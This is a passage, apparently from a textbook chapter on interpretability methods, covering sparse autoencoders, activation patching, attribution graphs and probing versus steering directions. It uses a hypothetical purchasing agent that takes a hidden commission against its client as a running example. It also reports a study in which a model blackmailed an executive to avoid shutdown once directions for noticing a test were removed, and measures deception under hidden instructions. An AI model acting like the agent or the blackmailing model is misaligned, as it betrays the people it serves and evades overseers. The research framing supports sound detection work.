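The nearly random directions also had more freedom to change than a limit of 0.8 suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The freedom therefore helped somewhat, but it doesn't explain most of the result.

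Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. Training clearly improves an SAE, but on the usual measures, fully trained SAEs score only slightly higher than SAEs that could not fully learn their directions or what to respond to. An interpretability score of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches one of the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

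In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. In one, researchers train a classifier with a deliberate bias, for example on data in which all the doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they remove the relevant latents. In the other, they check whether removing the latents for one category harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories. In some standard settings, the scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, which would mean, if the scores were accurate, that training made the SAEs worse.

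Chanin also ran the same tests on the same SAE five times. In one setting of the second test, the average score was 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably show which was better. Scores on most of the other tests varied much less between runs. The most reliable test measures how well a few latents can detect a concept, using 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but it was still poor at ranking SAEs that differed in only one setting. On several tests, when the training was repeated with three different seeds, a different SAE scored best each time.

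### Searching for candidates

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, by Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025), gives the main defence of SAEs in its title. Someone who already suspects greed can collect examples and train a probe, and simple methods like this often do at least as well as an SAE. But nobody can collect examples of a reason they haven't thought of. When researchers use an SAE to find such reasons, it matters less that another run would produce different latents, provided that they test each candidate by other means.

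*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE in this way to find differences between language models. The SAE's input combines a representation of each word in context with the probabilities the models assigned to that word. Its latents can then pick out specific kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, without anyone having to guess those kinds beforehand.

This defence answers the objection that SAEs are poor tools for known concepts, but it makes their low recovery of rare features more worrying. A motive that affects an agent's choice only when a certain kind of supplier appears would be rare in ordinary training text. Researchers can improve the odds of detecting it by training the SAE partly on the agent's own tasks, but finding nothing suspicious is still weak evidence that the agent has no such motive.

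A large search also produces false candidates. Suppose an analyst compares tasks in which the agent took the commission with tasks in which it did not, and tests each of 16,384 latents for a difference in activity. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a latent unrelated to the choice has a 5% chance of passing. If none of the latents is related, about 819 will pass by chance (16,384 × 0.05), and several of those will probably have labels that seem to explain the choice.

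One remedy is to repeat the test on new tasks. About 41 of the 819 would pass a second time by chance, and about two would pass a third. Another is to use a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 16,384 gives about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% but may exclude real effects if there are few tasks. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a method that accounts for searching across many latents. They shuffled their text samples between groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference for any latent each time. The largest difference in the real data is convincing only if it exceeds nearly all of these. Theirs did, and they put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 0.005.

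None of these corrections rules out a difference that is real but irrelevant. If the tasks in which the agent took the commission also had longer product descriptions, latents that respond to long descriptions would pass every test. The analyst should therefore compare tasks that are as similar as possible, as with the paired sentences about greed.

Suppose a latent for famous brands is still much more active when the agent takes the commission. The analyst can set it to zero and see whether the agent changes its choice, then do the same with other equally active latents. If only zeroing the brand latent changes the choice, the analyst has a named concept that was not on the original list and can collect examples to test it with the other methods. The analyst can also test the explanation without the SAE by giving the same supplier an unfamiliar name and rerunning the task.

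## Tracing how a concept is computed and used

Suppose that setting a latent for famous brands to zero makes the purchasing agent choose a different supplier. The brand concept evidently matters, but researchers still have to trace the computation to learn which parts of the network detect the name and how those parts influence the choice. Sharkey and colleagues divide such work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The parts can be latents, directions or the network's own components. In a transformer, the main components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's vector separately.

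### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution while the model runs. As with concept directions, setting the output to zero is not always neutral, so researchers often replace it with its average over many prompts. But the average can also be unnatural, as on the weekday circle, where the average of all seven days lies at the empty centre. Researchers can avoid this by using the component's output from another real prompt.

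Activation patching does this with a carefully chosen pair of prompts. In the clean prompt, supplier A pays the agent a commission, and in the corrupted prompt, supplier B pays it. Everything else is the same, including the number of tokens, so each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The score is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, so the agent follows the commission both times. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with its output from the clean run. If the score rises to 2, the patch restores this share of the effect:

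(2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75

The share depends on how the researcher measures the output. If "A" and "B" are the only possible answers, scores of 3, −1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of about 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88 for "A". The same patch restores about 0.9 of the effect when the effect is measured in probabilities.

The shares of different components need not add up to 1, because components can duplicate or depend on one another. Suppose either of two heads can provide the information about who pays the commission. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run will then make each head look important, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run will make each look useless, because the other head still provides the information. If the model needs both heads, the pattern reverses. Researchers who patch in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit. They will also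 miss any component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that identifies the task as choosing a supplier.

### Following a single path

A head can affect the answer directly or through later components, and path patching separates these routes. Suppose the patched head feeds a later head that compares the suppliers. The residual stream is a sum, so the researcher can subtract the first head's corrupted output from the comparing head's input and add the clean output in its place. Every other component still receives the first head's corrupted output. The researcher then lets the comparing head's new output affect the rest of the network.

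If the score rises from −1 to 1.4, this path restores 2.4 / 4 = 0.6 of the effect, compared with 0.75 for all the head's paths together. Most of that head's influence evidently passes through the comparing head. The remaining paths may not restore exactly 0.15 on their own, because the later layers are not linear.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Patching identifies which components matter, but not what they calculate. Causal abstraction, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests a specific hypothesis about that calculation. Suppose a researcher thinks the agent adds A's advantage in commission to A's advantage in price for the client, and chooses A if the total is positive.

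| | Commission advantage of A | Price advantage of A | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | A |
| Prompt 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Prompt 1 with the commission from prompt 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 | B |

The researcher identifies the directions that are supposed to hold the commission advantage and copies that part of the activation from prompt 2 into prompt 1. The proposed algorithm predicts that the agent will switch to B. This is a demanding test because the agent chose A on both original prompts, so an edit that only carried over the answer would produce A again. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions over many pairs of prompts. Guessing between two possible answers would give about 50%.

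### Backup components and dormant pathways

Ablation can understate a component's importance because other components can compensate for its loss. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found heads that copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads replaced much of the lost effect, and performance fell only slightly. If a head contributes 2 to a score and its backups replace 1.5 of that, ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.5. Researchers can detect this compensation by holding the later components at their original values, or by ablating the head together with its suspected backups.

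Patching can also combine activations that never occur together. In the commission example, one head carries the information that A pays, while the rest of the network has processed a text in which B pays. A later component might respond to the contradiction, and the researcher would mistake that response for part of the normal mechanism.

The risk is greater when researchers patch only part of an activation. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a patch can change behaviour through a dormant pathway, which the model does not use on ordinary prompts. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 when A pays the commission and −1 when B does, but later layers don't use it. Changing the second would strongly affect the answer, but it is always 0. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and neither number explains the agent's choice.

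Now the researcher patches along the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707). The activation for A extends 0.707 along it and the one for B extends −0.707, a difference of 1.414. Adding 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). Because the second number is now 1, the answer changes, and the researcher appears to have found where the model stores the commission. Replacing the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this illusion in the name-completion task and in factual recall.

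In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would also reject explanations that most people would consider correct. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that the problem is common, but the arithmetic still shows that a successful patch isn't enough evidence on its own. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole activation has none, researchers should look for a dormant pathway. They also need to rule out the possibility that information in the rest of the activation pushes the answer the other way.

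### Maps that fit any algorithm

To test an algorithm, researchers need a map between its variables and the network's activations. They usually require this map to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Sutter and colleagues achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name-completion task with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

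If researchers respond by allowing only linear maps, the conclusion depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and a failed test may mean only that the network stores the variable in another form. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. Researchers can fix the type of map in advance, test it on new prompts, and repeat the test, as controls, on an untrained network and with algorithms they believe are wrong. High accuracy is informative only if the controls score much lower.

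### How an attribution graph is built

Patching every component and path separately is slow, and whole heads often do several unrelated things. An attribution graph instead traces one output back through many small units at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built from a cross-layer transcoder. Only a few of the transcoder's latents are active at a time, as in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But an SAE reproduces its input activation, whereas a transcoder reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLP layers will add to it. Each latent reads at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones.

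Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement differs from the original too often to be treated as equivalent to it.

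The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt by adding error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. They also reuse two things from the original run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. These corrections guarantee that the model reproduces the original output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that both models use the same mechanism.

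With these parts fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions, each equal to the strength of an earlier latent multiplied by the weight of its connection. Suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a latent for Texas, 1 × 1 = 1 from a latent for capitals and −0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 3.5. The researchers draw these contributions as the edges of a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output.

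A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They estimate how much each latent influences the output through all paths and keep the most influential ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. On one prompt, moderate pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55. The share of inputs to the important nodes that came from latents and words, rather than from errors or pruned nodes, was 0.87 with moderate pruning and 0.70 with the default. The researchers then label the remaining latents, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting explanation on the original model.

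### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One ran from Dallas to Texas, which combined with "capital" to promote "Austin". The other ran directly from Dallas to "Austin", as would be expected if the model had memorised the link.

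The researchers chose their labels and groups before testing them on the original model. Suppressing the latents for Dallas also weakened those for Texas, but hardly affected a group that promotes naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing that group instead made the model continue with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, the researchers took the latents for California from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of those for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

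Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the cases they report as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that this sample is biased towards cases the method can handle. Even in these cases, the graph covers only a small part of what the model does.

### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, which is a serious gap for multiple-choice questions. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that information from the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model had recognised that option as correct. A graph of the purchasing agent could likewise trace "A" back to the line that describes supplier A without showing why the agent chose that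 supplier.

The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote saying it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them, so they don't appear in the graph of an answer about Michael Jordan. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. If an agent takes a commission because something has suppressed its concern for the client, a graph of that decision alone could miss the cause. Sometimes the error terms hide nearly all of the computation, as when the researchers traced the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters.

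A readable graph may still describe the replacement model better than the original. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first in the original model. But when they changed activations in both models, the results agreed reasonably well one layer later and much less well after many layers. The case studies are also fairly lenient tests, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, looked at the direction of the effect, and used the layers where the effect was largest.

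Latents are hard to label accurately even in arithmetic. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one route that estimates the size of the sum and another that finds its last digit. Suppressing latents for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing those for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers also mislabelled several latents at first, and corrected them after checking them against every two-digit addition. Similar mistakes would be harder to catch for a concept like greed, because nobody can list every possible case of it.

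### From whole circuits to practical tests

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. But in late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now prefers to start from a practical safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

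Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether a model's written reasoning involves the same concepts as its direct answer. They studied five open models that answered questions with and without reasoning first. They used an SAE to find the latents active in both cases, then removed those latents while the model answered directly. This lowered the probability of the answer, whereas removing random sets of other active latents had almost no effect. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop, since high overlap made a large effect only 8% more likely than it was overall. Some of the influential concepts never appeared in the written reasoning, so reading it is no substitute for intervening on the model.

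### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduced a simpler way to find the intermediate steps of a computation. The method, called the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction to every token in a model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider" captures how a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to output "spider", now or later in the text. TCAV uses a similar derivative for each input, but the Jacobian lens averages it over 1,000 prompts, so that the direction reflects a general tendency to output the word, whatever the context.

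When a model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, leaving the rest unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated such swaps on 50 two-step questions. The answer matched the new intermediate step in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These success rates are more informative than a single example like Dallas.

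The "spider" direction might have worked only because it also contained some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers compared the effects of swapping intermediate steps and swapping answers at different depths in the network. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then its number of legs.

A further experiment distinguishes representing a concept from using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens showed the language's name about equally often whatever the task. Replacing the concept "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a sentence in another language interrupted it. A probe would have found the concept in every task,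 including those the swap didn't affect.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, which a theory in neuroscience proposes as a small amount of information shared by many processes in the brain. The swaps are useful evidence about computation whether or not the comparison holds. The lens is clearly limited, because each direction stands for a single token and a list of active words doesn't show how they relate. "Greed", "client" and "refuse" could all be active in an agent that refuses to cheat its client and in one whose client refuses to be greedy.

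The researchers also used the lens to study honesty. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so the improvement on this test seems to depend largely on those representations.

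The result was weaker in a second test, in which the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23. But the removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase in the trained model may be unrelated to what it learned.

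### What a circuit could say about a value

Two agents can take the same commission for different reasons. One may represent the money as its own gain, while the other follows an instruction to maximize its employer's revenue. Patching can help distinguish them. If the researcher replaces the activations that represent who receives the money with those from a prompt in which the employer receives it, the first agent should stop pursuing the commission, while the second should continue. Unlike most steering, this test uses activations from a real prompt.

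Researchers can also use causal abstraction to study conflicts between values. In the algorithm proposed for the purchasing agent, the commission benefits the agent and a lower price benefits the client. If the swaps produce the predicted choices, the researcher has evidence of how the agent weighs its commission against the client's price, which the scores of two concept directions can't provide.

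But a circuit traced on one prompt explains only one output. A model writing a scene for Scrooge might use the same circuit to choose the greedy option, and the agent might use another mechanism when the commission is smaller or the client is a charity. The problem is worse when researchers can interpret only some of the graphs. Suppose a researcher traces 100 purchasing decisions, can interpret 25 of the graphs, and finds a route through personal gain in 20 of those. That is evidence of the route in 20 of the 100 decisions, and the 75 with uninterpretable graphs may work differently.

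To support a claim about a held value, researchers would need to propose the mechanism from some tasks and test it on others. Besides the variations that any test of a held value needs, the new tasks should include situations in which the model doesn't think it is being tested, because recognising a test can change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but often remarked that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most of the others, often on ethical grounds, so its restraint did not come only from recognising the test. Researchers who traced a circuit only in the original runs could have overestimated how firmly the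 model held to that restraint.

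## Why the methods can disagree about the same concept

TCAV can indicate that a concept lowers a network's output even when steering and patching show no effect. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this happens.

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, and the network outputs a score for adding a warning to a reply. A cautious reply adds (1, 0) to the activation and a formal one adds (0.6, 0.8). The score is 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second.

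| Reply | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cautious nor formal | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Cautious only | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Formal only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Cautious and formal | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |

Caution raises the output by 0.8. Formality changes it by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the network represents formality but doesn't use it for this output.

### Four methods on one small network

Suppose all four kinds of reply are equally common and an analyst wants to know whether formality matters. For TCAV, the analyst trains a maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. The second number is 0 for every informal reply and 0.8 for every formal one, so the boundary is a horizontal line and its normal is (0, 1). The output's sensitivity to this direction is 0.8 × 0 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.6. The gradient is the same for every reply,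 so the sensitivity is always negative and the TCAV score is 0. The analyst would wrongly conclude that formality always makes a warning less likely.

The derivative is correct, but formality produces a change along (0.6, 0.8), not (0, 1). Moving along (0, 1) adds formality and removes caution, because (0, 1) = 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.75 × (1, 0). The whole effect of −0.6 comes from the loss of caution.

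The difference in means gives the right answer. Formal replies average (1.1, 0.8) and informal ones (0.5, 0), so the difference is (0.6, 0.8) and the sensitivity is 0. Steering along this direction leaves the warning score unchanged.

Yet the classifier is the better detector. Along its direction, (0, 1), informal replies score 0 and formal ones 0.8, a gap of 0.8. Along the difference in means, (0.6, 0.8), a cautious informal reply scores 0.6 and a formal incautious one scores 1, a gap of only 0.4. Both directions separate these four replies perfectly, but with noisy activations the difference in means would make more mistakes.

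An SAE with two latents can learn both kinds of direction. If we ignore the slight shrinkage from the sparsity penalty, its encoder vector for formality is (0, 1.25), which points the same way as the classifier's normal. Its decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the difference in means. With a third latent, absorption could cause the formality latent to miss the cautious formal replies.

Patching agrees with the difference in means if the two replies differ only in formality. For example, replacing (1, 0) with (1.6, 0.8) leaves the output at 0.8. But patching only the component along the classifier's normal changes (1, 0) to (1, 0.8), an activation that no reply in the table produces, and the output falls to 0.32. Patching can therefore repeat TCAV's mistake if the researcher uses the classifier to choose what to patch.

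### Detecting a concept and encoding it

Neuroscientists encountered the same problem when they used classifiers to interpret brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. The filter corresponds to the detecting direction and the pattern to the encoding direction. Building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate requires a good filter, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

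In a simple example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first even though it records none of the signal. In another example, the optimal weights are (1, 2), and the larger weight belongs to the sensor that carries no information about the class.

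Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting a filter w into a pattern a:

a ∝ Σw

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. For the four replies, the rows of Σ are (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16). Multiplying Σ by the classifier's normal, (0, 1), gives (0.12, 0.16). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.6, 0.8), the correct encoding direction for formality. A filter and a pattern point in the same direction if the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is unlikely in a real network.

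### What the examples can separate

The difference in means is right about formality only because the examples are balanced. Suppose 90% of formal replies are cautious and only 10% of informal ones are. The difference in means then includes 0.8 of the caution direction and becomes (1.4, 0.8). Scaled to length 1, it is about (0.87, 0.50), with a sensitivity of 0.40, so formality seems to encourage warnings. Haufe's formula gives the same mixed direction. The maximum-margin classifier still gives a sensitivity of −0.6, because it depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. The two methods therefore give sensitivities with opposite signs, and neither is correct.

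The analyst can remove caution from the difference in means by comparing formal and informal replies separately within the cautious group and the incautious group. The difference is (0.6, 0.8) in both groups, so their average is also (0.6, 0.8). This correction requires examples of all four combinations of formality and caution.

If caution and formality always occur together, the only activations are (0, 0) and (1.6, 0.8). The classifier and the difference in means now produce the same direction, (0.894, 0.447), whether the analyst labels the examples "cautious" or "formal". The sensitivity along this direction is 0.447. An SAE needs only one latent for both concepts, and using two would raise the penalty from 1.79 to 2. Patching changes the output by 0.8 under either label. All the methods wrongly indicate that formality matters, so agreement between methods is weak evidence when they use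 the same examples.

An SAE trained on a much wider range of text might still have separate latents for the two concepts, because some of that text would contain one concept without the other. This is a good reason to compare a direction from labelled examples with the latents of an SAE trained on other data.

### Detecting and steering directions in real networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found TCAV's error in practice in *Navigating Neural Space*. They first built a two-number example like the one above, in which the output ignores the concept. The sensitivity measured with a classifier's CAV depended on the direction of unrelated variation in the data, while the sensitivity measured with the difference in means was always 0. They then trained image classifiers on artificial birds. One body part, such as the beak, defined each class and the other parts varied at random, so the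 networks had to use the defining part. The difference in means gave the most extreme TCAV scores possible for all three networks, as it should. CAVs from classifiers understated the dependence in two of them.

They also used CAVs to train networks to ignore a shortcut, a timestamp added to some of the skin-cancer images. In one network, the timestamp's share of the evidence for the prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when the CAV was computed as a difference in means, but only to 0.54–0.60 when it came from a classifier. In two other networks, no method reduced the timestamp's share by more than 0.03, so a more accurate direction doesn't guarantee a successful correction. The classifiers were still better at separating images with the concept from those without it, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for that purpose.

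For language models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between the two extremes. Each direction in the series is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference in means, Σ now describes only the variation within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. A small λ gives a detecting direction that avoids unrelated variation, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. In the small network with balanced examples, caution is the only variation within the formal and informal groups, and the formula becomes

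(0.6 / (0.25 + λ), 0.8 / λ)

As λ approaches 0, the direction approaches (0, 1). At λ = 0.25 it is about (0.35, 0.94), with a sensitivity of −0.28, and for very large λ it is close to (0.6, 0.8).

The researchers studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that a direction couldn't score higher just by disturbing the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best detecting direction had a small λ and the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means. Given one random text with the concept and one without, the best detectors ranked them correctly 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best detectors steered only 21–64% as strongly.

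The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. But the detection and steering optima stayed in the same order at almost every layer they tested, so the finding that detection and steering have different best directions is more reliable than any rule about exactly which direction steers best.

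The distinction also matters for comparing models. The researchers used neutral text to fit linear maps between the models' activations, then used these maps to transfer directions from one model to another. Transferred detectors kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance, while transferred difference-in-means directions kept 44–93% of the steering effect. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. Two models that seem to share a concept based on detection may still respond less similarly to steering.

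A concept can also be present without being steerable, like formality in the small network. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked best when the concept could be read through the model's own output weights. For continents, steering raised the probability of the target answer by up to 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to whether a number is odd or even, the change was typically below 0.01. The paper suggests that models store such concepts non-linearly. But formality is perfectly linear in the small network and still can't be steered, so failed steering alone can't show how a model stores a concept.

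### Decomposing a steering direction with an SAE

When researchers used SAEs to find out what a steering direction contains, they got a mixture of relevant and irrelevant latents, and the reconstructed directions often steered poorly. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) investigated why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using a direction for accepting correction from developers in the small model Gemma 2 2B.

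The SAE's output depended little on the steering direction. Its strongest latent had a strength of 95.04 for the steering direction and 89.06 for a vector of zeros. The next strongest had strengths of 36.34 and 35.94. Steering directions are much shorter than activations, so the encoder's constants determined most of the result.

Making the direction longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations contain some components regardless of the text, and the encoder's constants compensate for them. Subtracting one activation from another removes those components, but the encoder still applies the same constants, so the SAE activates latents unrelated to the steering direction.

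An SAE also can't represent a decrease in a concept. Suppose a steering direction in the small network runs from formal, incautious replies to cautious, informal ones. It is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), or one unit more caution and one unit less formality. The two-latent SAE calculates strengths of 1 for caution and −1 for formality, and the ReLU changes the −1 to 0. The reconstruction is (1, 0), so anyone reading the latents would think the direction only adds caution.

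This loss could be large in practice. Among the latents that were active on either side of the prompt pairs, 51.2% were more active on the side where the model resisted correction, so the steering direction should decrease them. A decrease in one latent can also appear as an increase in another. Mayne and colleagues found one latent that was strongly active when the model resisted correction, and another, with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to the first, that was rarely active on either side. Because the steering direction pointed away from the first latent, it pointed towards the second, and the SAE's decomposition of the direction included the second.

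They suggest decomposing the two activations separately and then subtracting the strengths. In the small network, this correctly gives +1 for caution and −1 for formality. However, the result includes errors from both reconstructions, and the researchers left testing to later work. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains an SAE on steering directions, without a constant in the decoder. Its components describe what the steering directions have in common, but researchers still have to work out what each component means and whether the model represents it in ordinary text.

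Other researchers train sparse autoencoders on differences between activations from the start. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) reports that this method's advantage over others was largest when concepts were correlated, a case where the difference in means has trouble. But on one of the simpler datasets, the method's directions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the correct ones, compared with 0.72 for a linear probe.

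### Combining labels with latents

An SAE can also help remove noise from a concept direction obtained from labelled examples. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) select the latents that best distinguish examples with a concept from those without it. They multiply the strengths of these latents by 10 to 100, rebuild the activations, and compute the concept direction from the rebuilt activations.

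In the small network, when 90% of formal replies are cautious, the difference in means is (1.4, 0.8), which has a sensitivity of 0.40 after scaling to length 1. The formality latent distinguishes the two groups best. Multiplying its strength by 10 adds 9 × (0.6, 0.8) to the difference, which becomes (6.8, 8.0). After the same scaling, the sensitivity falls to 0.06, close to the correct value of 0. The method leaves caution in the direction but makes it small relative to formality. It can do this only if the SAE has separate latents for the two concepts.

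In Llama-3.1-8B, the method improved steering in all 12 comparisons, which covered six concepts and two ways of finding a direction. The success rate rose by 2 to 16 percentage points, but with only 50 prompts per concept, that is one to eight more successful replies. Some of the improvement may come from extra tuning, because Zhao and colleagues tried many values for the number of latents and the multiplier, two settings the simpler methods don't have. More convincingly, amplifying latents outside the selected set usually made steering worse.

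A probe can also use latents as its input. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) picks the latents whose average strengths differ most between the two groups and trains a linear classifier on only those. Because each weight belongs to a labelled latent, an analyst might notice that a supposed greed probe relies on a latent for money. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no overall improvement in detection over ordinary methods on more than 100 datasets.

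The weights are also easy to misread, for the reason Haufe and colleagues identified. Suppose one latent responds to both greed and merchants, and another responds only to merchants. The best greed probe may subtract the second from the first, giving the merchant latent a large negative weight even if the model doesn't represent merchants as the opposite of greedy. Comparing each latent's average strength in greedy and non-greedy texts is a better guide to how the model represents greed.

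Some researchers build named concepts into the SAE. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and Shi (2025) first train an SAE without labels, then use labels to tie each named concept to its own latent and leave the other latents free. They tested this on GPT-2 with questions about invented biographies. In the simpler of two tasks, which had only six concepts, swapping one concept for another changed the answer as intended in 94.8% of cases.

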